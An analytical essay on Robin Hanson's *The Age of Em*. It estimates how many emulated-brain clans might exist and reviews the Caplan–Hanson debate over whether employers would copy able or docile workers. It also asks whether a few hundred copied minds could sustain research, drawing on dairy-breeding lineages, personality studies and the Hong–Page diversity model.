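| Number of clans | Tail power 2 | Tail power 1 | Tail power 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 176 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 34 | 2.5 |

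At a tail power of one, increasing the number of clans from 36 to 1,000 only triples the effective number. The disagreement between Hanson's estimates therefore matters less than it appears, and inequality among clans matters more. With a tail power of one half, Hanson's example for firms within a product category, the largest clan does about 61 per cent of the work however many small clans there are.

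Hanson thinks probably no clan would hold more than a third of the total, so he cannot mean the brand pattern to apply to the whole economy. If the largest of 300 clans held a third, the tail power would be about 0.7 and the effective number of clans would be about seven.

### How many occupations could one clan serve?

Hanson faces a similar puzzle with firms. A few large ones dominate most product categories, yet the sizes of all firms together have a tail power near one. He infers that product categories themselves vary widely in size, and that firms do badly when they try to handle too many of them. If clans have the same difficulty, the total is

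number of clans = occupations × clans per occupation ÷ occupations per clan.

With 1,000 occupations and three clans in each, there would be 3,000 originals if each clan kept to one occupation and 300 if each served ten. For there to be only 36 originals, each clan would have to serve about 83 occupations. Each occupation would probably have at least two clans, since the wage rule Hanson gave io9 includes whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

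The effective number also depends on how large the occupations are. If the three clans in each occupation divide the work 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the effective number per occupation is about 2.2. With 1,000 occupations of equal size and no overlap, the whole economy's effective number is about 2,200. If the occupations' sizes are instead proportional to one divided by their rank, it falls to 74. There are still 3,000 originals, but most of them work in small occupations.

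A clan with a good reputation might keep specialists out of a second job that is similar to its own, even if they would be better at it, but it would struggle to do so in a very different job. The best of 10 billion people at one job is 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the two jobs is 0.95, that person will on average be 6.1 standard deviations above the mean at the second. By the same conversion to output as before, a specialist in the second job produces about 7 per cent more than that person. At a correlation of 0.8, the specialist produces about a third more.

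Even a lead of 7 per cent is valuable in a large trade. On a contract costing $1.20 an hour, it is worth about 8 cents an hour, which would repay a $10 million scan and the $20,000 of training after about 6,000 careers. Smaller trades might use a clan from a related trade. But in an economy of a trillion workers, an occupation that employs one worker in a million still has a million jobs, easily enough to pay for its own specialist. As the emulated population grows, more originals become worth scanning. The total would stay at a few hundred only if there were few distinct kinds of skill, or if employers valued familiar clans enough to give up several per cent of output.

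Each occupation would have additional clans because its best candidates differ only slightly, and local knowledge or a customer's taste can outweigh a 3 per cent lead.

### Would the number rise or fall over time?

New scans could add clans or replace old ones. In 1994 Hanson thought children would be a poor investment, because adult uploads could supply new perspectives more cheaply. In *The Age of Em* he expects later scans of young people. These might displace many of the earliest clans without increasing the total number.

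People not yet born would add almost no originals. About 130 million people are born each year. If each person's ability is an independent draw, the chance that a year's births include someone better at a given job than all 10 billion earlier people is about 1.3 per cent. Across 1,000 occupations, that is about 13 new leaders a year. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two of calendar time, so it would end before any of them were old enough to work.

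In *Variations*, a later chapter of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson predicts that the top clans will slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital. He mentions new tweaks to emulated minds, random drift in how much capital each clan owns, and better knowledge of which clans suit which jobs.

Drift alone could greatly reduce the effective number of clans. Suppose a thousand clans start out equal in size, and each then grows or shrinks at random by about 10 per cent a year. After a hundred years, the effective number would have fallen to about 370, even though no clan was better than any other. Clans running at a thousand times human speed would go through that century in about five calendar weeks.

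Better knowledge of who suits which job could raise or lower the number of originals. Employers might discover that a famous clan was good at work it had never tried, or that an obscure clan was better at work the famous one already did. Branwen's essay describes clans gradually sorting themselves into the work that suits them best. Fewer clans would then do each job, but the economy as a whole could still have many.

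### Dairy bulls and polo ponies

Dairy farming is a real case where the best performers became cheap to reproduce. According to Scientific American's *From Two Bulls, Nine Million Dairy Cows*, American farmers began using artificial insemination in the 1940s and later learned to freeze semen, so a bull could father calves long after his death. Sellers recorded how much milk each bull's daughters gave, and farmers bought semen from the bulls with the best results. One bull born in 1974 had more than 80,000 offspring.

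In the early 1950s, about 1,800 bulls were represented in the population of Holsteins, the most numerous dairy breed in North America. *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages is present in North American Holsteins* (2015) traces the male lines of 62,897 bulls born between 1950 and 2013. By the 2010s, 51.06 per cent of the bulls descended through their fathers from a bull called Elevation and 48.78 per cent from one called Chief, both born in the 1960s. A third line had the remaining 0.16 per cent, which gives an effective number of 2.0 male lines.

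Jerseys, another dairy breed, had a similar result with different bulls. According to Hoard's Dairyman's *Blood flows freely from top Jersey bulls*, nearly 99 per cent of the Jersey bulls that North American breeders use for artificial insemination trace to one of two sires, and 66.1 per cent trace to the same one. If a breed is like an occupation, this fits Hanson's expectation that a few clans would dominate each occupation.

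Male lines exaggerate the concentration, however, because they trace only fathers and ignore everything that a calf inherits through its mother and grandmothers. UC Davis' *Genomes of two champion bulls sequenced* puts Chief's contribution to the genomes of North American Holstein cows at about 7 per cent, even though nearly half of the bulls carry his Y chromosome. Every bull on sale is also a new mixture of genes, so a male line is very different from a clan whose members all began with the same brain. Scientific American reports that the breed's effective population size is below 50, but geneticists use that measure to track inbreeding, so it is not comparable with the effective number of originals.

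Inbreeding limits the spread of a popular bull's genes. It lowers fertility and makes a calf more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. In the 1990s, farmers began to see calves with fatal defects, which researchers traced to the third Holstein line, descended from a bull called Star. Farmers stopped using his descendants, and the line almost vanished. Copying an emulation involves no mating, so inbreeding would not limit how many times employers could copy the same person.

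Cattle breeding also gives some evidence that early leaders don't keep their advantage permanently. Marlu Milestone was the leading Jersey sire in the 1960s and 1970s, but his male line began to shrink in the 1980s, and two other sires now dominate the breed. Breeders, however, could produce better bulls in each generation, whereas a replacement in an emulation economy would have to come from scanning someone new or tweaking an existing mind.

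Farmers have been reluctant to pay for variety. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University used stored semen from two old bulls unrelated to Elevation and Chief to breed a small herd with the lost male lines. The new bulls ranked about average and little of their semen has sold, although the researchers hope that their genes will prove useful to the breed. A farmer who buys semen from an average bull bears the cost of a choice that would benefit every farmer in the future. An employer choosing between a leading clan and a rare one would have the same reason to choose the leader.

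Argentine players have used cloned polo ponies, which are closer to copied workers than the bulls' descendants are, because a clone carries nearly all of the original's genes. Branwen's essay cites them as an example of how trainers could work faster with an animal whose twin they already know. But each clone still has to grow up and learn the game. If genes account for half the variation in a skill, the average clone will keep only half of the champion's lead over other ponies. A copied emulation would keep all of the original's lead over other workers and could start work the same day.

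## Would the market choose able people or docile ones?

Since employers can gain as much from a cheap worker as from a good one, the leading clans might descend from brilliant people, or from people who put up with almost anything. The second quality is usually called *compliance*, but that word covers three separate traits, which are willingness to accept low pay, to be copied and ended, and to obey orders. A person can have one of these without the others. A novelist may write for almost nothing but reject every change her editor suggests, and a career soldier may follow any order but insist on a pension.

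### Which kinds of compliance the wage argument requires

The wage argument requires workers to accept low pay only when they agree to be copied. Ada, the emulated contract lawyer, has to agree to another copy knowing that it will earn $1.20 an hour. Even a tough negotiator will agree if she thinks such a life is worth living. Her copies may then ask for more, but nobody will pay it while equally good lawyers work for $1.20. Workers' reluctance to ask for a raise saves employers money today, but it would save them almost nothing in that market.

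The argument also requires Ada to accept being copied, but it doesn't require her copies to accept being ended. If they all insisted on staying alive, they could work full careers and then retire, running at a slow speed, and their numbers would still push wages down. They would lose only the jobs that spurs can do more cheaply.

Obedience plays no part in the argument. Ada can sell contracts to her clients without ever having a manager. An employer would care about obedience only if disobedient workers produced less or needed expensive supervision, and both effects fit into the earlier formula for the cost of a unit of work. If *s* is the hourly cost of supervising a worker and repairing any damage she does, the cost per unit becomes

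(h + m + s) / q,

where *h* is the running cost, *m* the extra income she insists on and *q* her hourly output. Much of the dispute between Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan is about how large *s* would be, and whether people with a low *s* also have a low *q*.

### Caplan's objection and Hanson's reply

In his review for Econlib, Caplan objects to how Hanson reasons from people to emulations. Hanson often argues that emulations will behave as humans typically do in the same situation, because they are copies of humans. But he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why employers would not pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve them without complaint. If they did, most of Hanson's detail about how emulations live would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

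This objection is sound whichever trait employers select for, because ordinary people are a poor guide to a group chosen for being unusual. Hanson's own version of the forecast has the same difficulty, since few ordinary people resemble Olympic gold medallists.

Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have always varied in how hard they work and how much they submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Employees in rich countries now accept more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand these people by analogy with ourselves, and Hanson thinks we could understand emulations the same way if they were somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are. He suggests the few hundred most productive people alive today as a closer comparison.

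Hanson argues that the most productive workers are nothing like robots. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says he and Caplan agree that the outcome will be driven by competition, which will favour the most productive combinations of people, mental tweaks, training and working habits. He challenges Caplan to name any workers or groups of workers who are both robot-like and exceptionally productive. Hanson had drawn on dozens of articles about what predicts productivity while writing his book, and he had never come across one that linked high productivity to being robot-like.

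Caplan did not name any. He replied in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend resources frightening them into compliance. He says American slave owners sent rebellious people to "breakers" for this reason, and that choosing whom to emulate would achieve the same result faster. His argument assumes that emulations would be property. In a separate post, Caplan (2016) adds that humans would initially decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. He also corrects Hanson's account of his position, saying that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality", not that all of them would be slaves with none. Even so, this is a claim about which people employers would choose, which is different from the fear in the *Book Review* that competition would strip minds of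 everything except work.

In a response added to *My Caplan Turing Test* on 28 July 2016, Hanson wrote that docility could outrank a worker's other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Docility also seems ill suited to jobs that require creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuasion. An owner would therefore have to accept either expensive rebellions or the drawbacks of extreme docility, and free workers would have an advantage in both cases.

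Hanson's challenge is weaker than it looks, because the most productive people he knows of became known partly by promoting themselves, choosing their own projects and refusing bad offers. He and Caplan might never have heard of an equally gifted person who did whatever she was told, but employers who could test millions of candidates would find her. This shows only that such people might exist, though, and Caplan offers no evidence that they are common or that they would outperform everyone else.

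### The five-page audit

Hanson asked Caplan how accurate *The Age of Em* was by standard academic theories, given its assumptions. Caplan answered that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the book's details were wrong. Hanson thought most of the book did not depend on docility, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

Caplan reported the result in *Hanson's Predictions*. He drew pages only from the parts on economics, organisation and sociology, which are three of the book's six. A random number generator picked pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. He quoted passages from each page and gave a short verdict on each. He agreed, for example, that firms could copy their most productive teams and so displace weaker firms quickly. But he saw no reason for robot-like workers to form clans, since they would belong to their human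 owners' teams. He was unsure how to score the exercise but was now "more inclined to say Robin's only 80% wrong".

Hanson counted 23 quotations and set four aside. In one, Caplan disputed the meaning of a word, and in another he said he could not judge. Hanson thought Caplan had misread the other two. Of the remaining 19, Caplan accepted seven and rejected 12, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 rejections followed from Caplan's view that emulations would be robot-like. Without that premise, Hanson wrote, Caplan would have found him only 31 per cent wrong.

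These percentages depend heavily on how one counts. Caplan marked three of his seven acceptances "very vague, but ok". Counting those as rejections gives 15 out of 19, or 79 per cent, almost exactly his own figure. Hanson gets 31 per cent by treating all six claims about robot-like workers as correct once the premise is dropped. Leaving them out would give six rejections out of 13, or 46 per cent.

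The sample is also small. Even if the 19 verdicts were independent, a rate of 63 per cent would be consistent with a true rate of about 41 to 81 per cent across those parts of the book. They are not independent, because neighbouring sentences on a page often rest on the same idea. The pages were chosen at random, but Caplan chose which claims to quote from them, out of what Hanson estimates were about 35.

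The audit measures only how often one economist agreed with another, and nobody can yet check the forecasts against events. It does show that a single premise accounts for about half of their disagreement on those pages, and that they hardly disagree about how many people would be copied. Both men expect employers to copy a small, carefully chosen group, but they disagree about who would be in it.

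### Personality and job performance

*People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2024) reviews evidence that workers doing the same job differ substantially and persistently in output. Employers would therefore lose output if they chose docile workers who were less able. How much they would lose depends on how ability and docility are correlated.

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits. Conscientious people are organised and persistent, agreeable people are cooperative and trusting, and neurotic people are prone to anxiety and low mood. The other two traits are extraversion and openness to new ideas. Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick (2022) combined 54 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies, covering more than half a million people. Conscientiousness correlated with job performance at 0.20 and neuroticism at −0.15. Agreeableness correlated at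 0.10 with performance in general, which included students' grades as well as work.

These relationships are weak. Suppose that one standard deviation of performance multiplies output by 1.25, the factor implied by Hanson's estimates of the best worker's lead. Someone two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness would then produce about 9 per cent more than the average worker. Someone equally high in agreeableness would produce about 5 per cent more, and someone equally high in neuroticism about 6 per cent less. The figure for agreeableness may be too high, because many studies measure performance by asking supervisors, who may give better ratings to people they find easy to manage.

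Docility is not one of the five traits, but Hanson reports in *The Future of Slavery* that psychologists group it with being submissive, dependent and pliant, under passivity. Passive people tend above all to be neurotic, but also agreeable and less open. Only the agreeableness would help in most jobs, so he concludes that docility does not tend to make workers productive. He based this on a quick survey of the literature. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called the survey too quick and some of its historical statements wrong, but Hansen's objections were about the history of slavery, not personality.

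The link between passivity and neuroticism supports Hanson's case less than it seems to. Suppose passivity correlated at 0.3 with neuroticism. Someone two standard deviations above average in passivity would then be 0.6 standard deviations more neurotic than average, which would reduce their output by about 2 per cent. An equal correlation with agreeableness would offset more than half of that loss. In any case, employers could look for a docile person who was also calm and gifted, rather than accept a typical one.

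Caplan's description of the ideal worker also mixes traits that psychologists distinguish. A "humble workaholic" sounds more conscientious than passive, and conscientiousness is the personality trait that best predicts performance. Hanson also expects emulations to work long hours, so the remaining dispute is whether the best workers would also be submissive.

Submissiveness might help employers in ways that measures of output miss. A newer review by Jan Luca Pletzer and Loes Abrahams, which Stewart-Williams summarises in *Personality at Work*, considers three aspects of performance: doing the core tasks of the job, helping the organisation beyond them, and breaking its rules or harming it. Christopher Berry, Deniz Ones and Paul Sackett (2007) pooled earlier studies of misconduct and found that agreeableness correlated at −0.46 with mistreating colleagues and −0.32 with offences against the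 employer, such as theft. Both correlations are much stronger than the one between agreeableness and performance in general. An employer who suffers badly from misconduct therefore has a reason to prefer agreeable workers even if they draft no more contracts than anyone else. In his own survey, Hanson found no data on what buyers of slaves paid for docility, but they did pay more for someone with a guarantee against running away, which hints at a similar preference.

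### Evidence from workers who can quit

Nearly all of this research is about free employees. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan considers it irrelevant because studies of what makes workers productive seldom include slaves. The objection has some force even if emulations are free, because their position in the labour market would be very different from ours.

Wages are the least reliable evidence. Timothy Judge, Beth Livingston and Charlice Hurst (2012) found that agreeable people, especially men, earn less than others. They may be less productive, or they may be worse at negotiating pay. Among emulations, negotiating skill would matter little, and only the difference in output would remain. *Personality influences individual productivity and wages* (LSE Business Review, 2016) describes an attempt to separate the two explanations by giving people the same task in a laboratory,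 where there was no salary to negotiate. Conscientious people performed better and neurotic people worse.

Motivation is harder to carry over. Many of today's most productive people work for money, fame or the freedom to choose their own projects. One of a billion copies earning $1.20 an hour could expect very little of any of these. A scientist who does superb work in the hope of a prize might do mediocre work without that hope, so Hanson's few hundred most productive people might not be the most productive as emulations. Those who kept up their output would be people who enjoy the work itself or take pride in doing it well. They would work hours like those of Caplan's workaholics, but such people can be very stubborn about how a job should be done.

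Copying would also change how much trouble a difficult personality causes. A firm may tolerate one brilliant employee who ignores instructions, because the others can work around her. If she filled ten thousand posts, every office would have the same problem. But a way of managing her that worked in one office would probably work in the rest.

Employers could test candidates directly instead of relying on studies of human staff. Caplan suggests creating a few dozen copies of a candidate and seeing what they can achieve. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubts that this would reveal much unless the work stayed uniform for long periods. A trial of a few hours could measure how fast a candidate drafts contracts, but not how well she would run a department for twenty years.

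### How much ability would employers have to give up?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects investors to create "voluntary slaves" by copying workers who are willing to work for subsistence wages. He thinks investors could, with enough selection and perhaps some changes to the workers' minds, produce workers who would hand any surplus income back to their owners. It would then make little difference whether the law treated the workers as free.

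In an online discussion of the book, one participant replied that selecting people for their eagerness to donate to an employer is fanciful and beside the point. In a competitive economy with low wages, the participant argued, the important trait is willingness to be copied knowing that the copies will earn little. If a large fraction of people are willing, employers hardly need to select for it.

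The reply is right about ordinary competition, because a worker on a subsistence wage has no surplus to give back. But Bostrom's donors would matter if a government enforced a minimum wage above subsistence. They would return part of their wages and so cost employers less than other workers, and the law would not stop people from winning jobs by accepting low pay.

Order statistics show how much ability employers would lose if few people were willing. Suppose there are 10 billion people, ability follows a normal distribution, and willingness has nothing to do with ability. If one person in a thousand is willing, employers choose from 10 million people instead of 10 billion. The best of them lies on average 5.30 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 6.45 for the best person overall. At a factor of 1.25 per standard deviation, the best willing person produces

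1.25^(5.30 − 6.45) = 0.77

times as much, or 23 per cent less.

| Share of people who are willing | Best willing person (standard deviations above the mean) | Output relative to the best person overall |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.45 | 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 6.34 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 6.09 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.71 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.30 | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.85 | 56% |

A loss of 23 per cent is much larger than the 3 per cent gap between the best person and the runner-up. But the best willing person would still produce more than three times as much as the median worker. The work would also be just as concentrated as before, though among different people.

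The loss also limits what reluctant people could demand. The best person in the world could ask up to 29 per cent more than her willing rival costs and still be the one copied, because her higher output would cover the difference. She would lose the job only if she demanded more than that or refused at any price.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that willingness and ability are unrelated. Able people have better alternatives, so they might be less inclined to volunteer. A correlation of −0.3 between ability and the trait behind willingness would raise the loss at one in a thousand from 23 per cent to about 40 per cent, while a correlation of +0.3 would lower it to about 8 per cent.

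One in a thousand may be too pessimistic, at least as an estimate of how many people would be willing to be copied. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, a little over a quarter thought a person would survive the replacement of their brain by a digital emulation, while just over half thought the person would die. Philosophers are not typical, and answering a survey is easier than submitting to a scan that destroys the brain. But if one person in ten were willing, employers would lose only about 8 per cent of output.

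### Beliefs about the end of a copy

An employer gains far more from a worker who agrees to be ended than from one who asks for modest wages. Hanson estimates that using spurs at least halves the cost of a worker. If each standard deviation of ability multiplies output by 1.25, halving the cost is worth as much as raising ability by 3.1 standard deviations, and cutting it to a third is worth as much as raising ability by 4.9.

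Employers would therefore accept a much smaller pool of candidates to get people willing to be spurs. If only one person in a million were willing, there would be 10,000 candidates in the world, and the best of them would produce 56 per cent as much as the best person overall. If using spurs halved the hourly cost, each contract would still be 11 per cent cheaper. For work that suits spurs, the market would select for the beliefs about identity that make people willing to be spurs, almost regardless of how rare those beliefs were.

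The right belief is that when a spur ends, its time is forgotten but no one has died. Some sedatives leave patients awake during a medical procedure but unable to remember it afterwards, and most patients do not think that someone died during the procedure. A person who thinks of a spur's hour of work the same way can agree to a thousand spurs a day.

Employers would also need copies who keep to the agreement after the original has signed it. A selfish person who feels no connection to her copies might consent to their ending because she would lose nothing. But each copy would be just as selfish, and would care about its own survival once the hour was nearly up. It might stop working, bargain for more time or try to escape. The person who regards the hour as forgotten time is a better choice, because her copy shares the belief that made her agree. If copies could not resist, employers would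 have less reason to prefer her.

People may also feel differently when the end is close. Employers could test this by running a small number of spurs and watching what they did in their last few minutes. Later spurs would start from the same saved state, so how the first thousand behaved would be a good guide to how the next million would behave on similar tasks.

This kind of selection would be weaker in jobs that require a long memory, such as managing people. The long-lived workers in these jobs could hold any view about spurs, unless they had to split off spurs for part of the work.

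### What obedience is worth

The same arithmetic applies to obedience, and it puts a number on Hanson's point about rebellion. If an employer chose only from the most obedient 0.1 per cent of people, and obedience was unrelated to ability, output would again fall by 23 per cent. The employer would gain only if less supervision, sabotage and refusal saved more than 23 per cent of the cost of employing the abler worker.

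Employers would not have to go that far, however. Suppose that each standard deviation of docility cuts the cost of employing someone by 5.4 per cent, which makes it worth a quarter as much as a standard deviation of ability. The best hire among 10 billion people would then be 6.26 standard deviations above average in ability and 1.56 in docility. She would produce only 4 per cent less than the most able person in the world, and she would be easy to work with, though about 6 per cent of people today are at least as docile.

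The market would choose Caplan's robot-like workers if docility were worth as much as ability. The worker offering the best value would then be 4.56 standard deviations above average in both, and fewer than one person in 300,000 is that docile. But it is hard to see how extra docility could stay so valuable at such extremes. Once a worker does what her employer asks and causes no trouble, the employer would save little by finding someone even more submissive.

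The value of obedience also depends on whether anyone is there to give orders. If workers ran at a thousand times human speed, a human owner who checked on them once a day would see them only once every 2.7 years of their time. McCluskey compares this to managing sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and thinks a firm under close human control would be too static to compete. Other emulations would have to manage the workers and would need wide discretion to do so. These managers would have to be trustworthy when no one was watching, but people who wait for instructions would be poorly suited to the job.

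Caplan's warning about hand-picked samples therefore applies most strongly to calmness about the end of a copy, a trait he does not emphasise. Employers could fill most jobs with people whose temper and independence were within the normal range, but for spur work they would have to pick people with this calmness. Ordinary human attitudes to death would be a poor guide to how those people would behave.

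## Could a few hundred kinds of mind do a civilisation's research?

If copies of Ada draft a thousand contracts, the clients lose nothing by sharing a lawyer. In research, though, part of the value comes from differences between researchers. A second scientist who checks a result is useful only if she might notice something the first one missed, and a copy of the first may well miss it too. But copying would put the best scientist in the world in every laboratory.

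### The best scientist in every post

Hanson estimates that the best person in the world at a job produces four to five times as much as the median person. Working scientists are already well above the median, so the gain over them would be smaller. At the same factor of 1.25 per standard deviation, the best person would produce about two and a half times as much as someone who outperforms 99 per cent of humanity.

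Employers could also spend far more on educating a scientist before copying her, because they would pay for it only once. Suppose 100,000 copies of one scientist each work for 20,000 hours. A training programme costing $1 million would add a twentieth of a cent to the cost of each hour, and one costing $1 billion would add only 50 cents.

Employers could also run researchers from a saved, rested state, as with the emulated surgeon. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that a worker could prepare for a task before engineers saved her. A chemist might spend a month mastering a problem and listing 500 possible approaches. Then 500 rested copies of her could each try one approach for an hour. Shulman thinks this method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

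### Experiments on identical subjects

Shulman expects a more important gain from cumulative improvements in training. Teachers could try different methods on thousands or millions of copies of one person, test the results, then start the next round from the copies that did best and delete the rest. Engineers could test changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or brain surgery in the same way. Most such changes would probably leave the subject impaired or mentally ill, so these trials would need subjects who accepted that many of them would be deleted.

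Copies suit experiments because they start out identical. Suppose a new way of teaching statistics raises test scores by one point, and ordinary students' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. A trial would need about 3,500 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the students were copies of one person and their scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points, about 140 in each group would be enough, because the required number is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* estimates that a clan of biological clones could run 10 to 100 times as many experiments of equal quality as an organisation with the same number of randomly chosen people.

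However, the results might hold only for that clan. As Branwen puts it, "in Clone World, scientists can cure cancer in Mikes". This matters a great deal for psychology or medicine, though hardly at all when a clan tests teaching methods on itself to learn how to teach its own members. A trial on a million copies of one person gives very precise results about that person, but it is a sample of one for learning how people in general respond.

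Researchers could repeat the trial in many clans, but someone would have to pay. A clan that already benefits from a discovery gains nothing by finding out whether it would help competitors. Branwen therefore expects clans to keep more of their knowledge secret, which would slow science.

### What shared mistakes cost

Scientists often have to judge things that nobody can check yet, such as how likely a drug is to work or whether a line of research deserves more money. Institutions usually ask several people and combine their answers, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out.

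Suppose *N* judges each give an estimate, and let *s*² be the variance of each judge's error, meaning its average squared size around the mean. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. When we add up the errors, the judges contribute *Ns*² individually and *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*² through the pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks to nothing, but the first stays at *rs*² however many judges there are. For comparison, the average of *M* independent judges has a variance of *s*²/*M*. The panel is therefore worth

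*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent judges, which can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 independent judges, and a trillion copies are worth no more than two.

Nobody knows what *r* would be for copies of one person. Some of a scientist's errors come from passing circumstances, such as tiredness or the first approach she happened to try, and these would differ from copy to copy. Others come from her education, habits of thought and taste in problems, which all her copies share. If the two sources contribute equally to the variance, *r* is 0.5. A lower *r* would not always mean a more accurate average, because more careless slips would reduce *r* without reducing the error the copies share.

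The formula matters little in routine work, because a client needs one sound contract rather than the average of a thousand. A mistake shared by Ada's copies will appear in every contract, but once someone finds it, the whole clan can stop making it. Shared error also does less harm in research when a quick test can settle who is right. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, contrast mathematics with materials science. A proof-checking program can accept a proof or locate an error within seconds, whereas an attempt to make a new material can take months and still leave researchers arguing about the result. A shared blind spot could therefore last much longer in materials science.

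### How much would several hundred clans help?

Members of different clans would share fewer errors than copies of one person, but they would still share some, because they would have read the same textbooks and followed the same fashions. Let *c* be the correlation between the errors of two judges from different clans. With *K* clans of equal size, each supplying many copies, the variance of the average approaches

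*s*²(*c* + (*r* − *c*)/*K*).

The table gives the number of independent judges that such a panel is worth when *r* is 0.5.

| Number of clans | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| 300 | 600 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 5 |

If people from different clans have no errors in common, every additional clan is valuable. But if their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, a panel from 300 clans is almost as accurate as a panel of everybody on Earth. A few hundred originals would therefore be enough for combining judgements, as long as all of them worked on the question. A panel from only three clans would be substantially less accurate.

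The table assumes clans of equal size. If some clans are much larger than others and every copy's opinion counts equally, *K* should be the effective number of originals, which was only about 24 in the earlier example of 300 unequal clans. An institution could avoid this reduction by averaging the opinions within each clan and giving each clan's average equal weight.

Some discoveries depend more on one person having an unusual idea than on good average judgement. Suppose only one person in a thousand would ever think of a particular idea, however long they worked on the problem. The chance that at least one of 300 originals would think of it is 26 per cent, and with ten originals it is 1 per cent. Making more copies of them doesn't raise these chances. Among 100,000 different researchers, someone would almost certainly have the idea. The originals would be exceptional people, so their chances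 might be better than this, but employers would have chosen them for reliable output, which may not go with a talent for unusual ideas.

### Small improvements

Hanson conceded in 1994 that large families of copies might do worse in creative trades. A passage from *The Age of Em* gives a reason why this might not slow growth much. Most research that leads to innovation is applied, he argues, so most progress would come from many small improvements that people make while working. He also expects improvements to spread faster than they do today, because products would vary less and firms could copy their most productive teams whole. Caplan quotes the passage in *Hanson's Predictions* and asks why the pattern would not reverse if the innovators were all so alike, but he offers no evidence that it would.

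Hanson's argument is stronger for improvements that depend on being in the right place. A billion copies of Ada would work in many thousands of offices, with different clients and problems, so they would notice different things even though they thought alike. A trick that helped one copy would probably suit the others, because they have the same habits.

Caplan's doubt is stronger when an improvement depends on somebody disliking the way things are done. If Ada doesn't mind a tedious filing system, a billion copies of her may put up with it indefinitely, while a less patient colleague would have replaced it in a week. Fundamental research is more exposed to this problem because scientists in different places often study the same data and the same theory. Less of the variety then comes from their working conditions, so more has to come from differences between the scientists themselves.

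### Would a mixed team beat copies of the best?

Hong and Page (2004) used a simulation in their well-known paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* to argue that variety can matter more than ability. They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Simulated problem-solvers searched the circle for high values, each using three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. A solver looked ahead by each step in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to one. In a team, each member started where the previous one had stopped.

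Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while teams of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers had similar rules and tended to get stuck at the same points. With 20 members per team, the gap narrowed, with the best solvers averaging 93.78 and the random solvers 94.72.

In one representative run, the best individual solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing solvers at random sacrificed very little ability. Choosing researchers at random would sacrifice far more if some are several times as productive as others. Expertise also has little use when the values are random, because finding a good point gives no clue to where a better one might be.

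Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random team of problem solvers will outperform an equally large team of the best performers, chosen from a much larger pool. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best one, and that a single solver is the best overall. It also assumes that wherever a search could stop short of the best solution, at least one solver can find an improvement.

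In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it can fail when two solutions have the same value. She argued that the corrected version is trivial. Suppose each face of a die stands for one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Picking the fifty best performers from 10,000 rolls instead produces fifty copies of the best solver, who all get stuck wherever she does.

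Thompson concluded that the theorem is of no use to an ordinary employer, who cannot clone job applicants. This objection does not apply to an employer of emulations, who could copy them. Another of her objections still applies, which is that the theorem assumes fifty copies working together do no better than one. That rules out any sensible division of labour. The 500 copies of the chemist would violate this assumption, because each would try a different approach.

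When Thompson ran the simulation herself, teams chosen to be as different as possible did worse than the median random team. She therefore attributes the original result to randomness, whose benefits computer scientists have long known. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models cannot reliably show when.

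The argument is still right that copying has a weakness. If the best chemist would never get past some obstacle, neither would a million copies of her, though a slightly less able chemist might. But that is no reason to pick the other chemists at random. An institute could employ copies of the ten best chemists in the world, in equal numbers, instead of copies of the best one alone.

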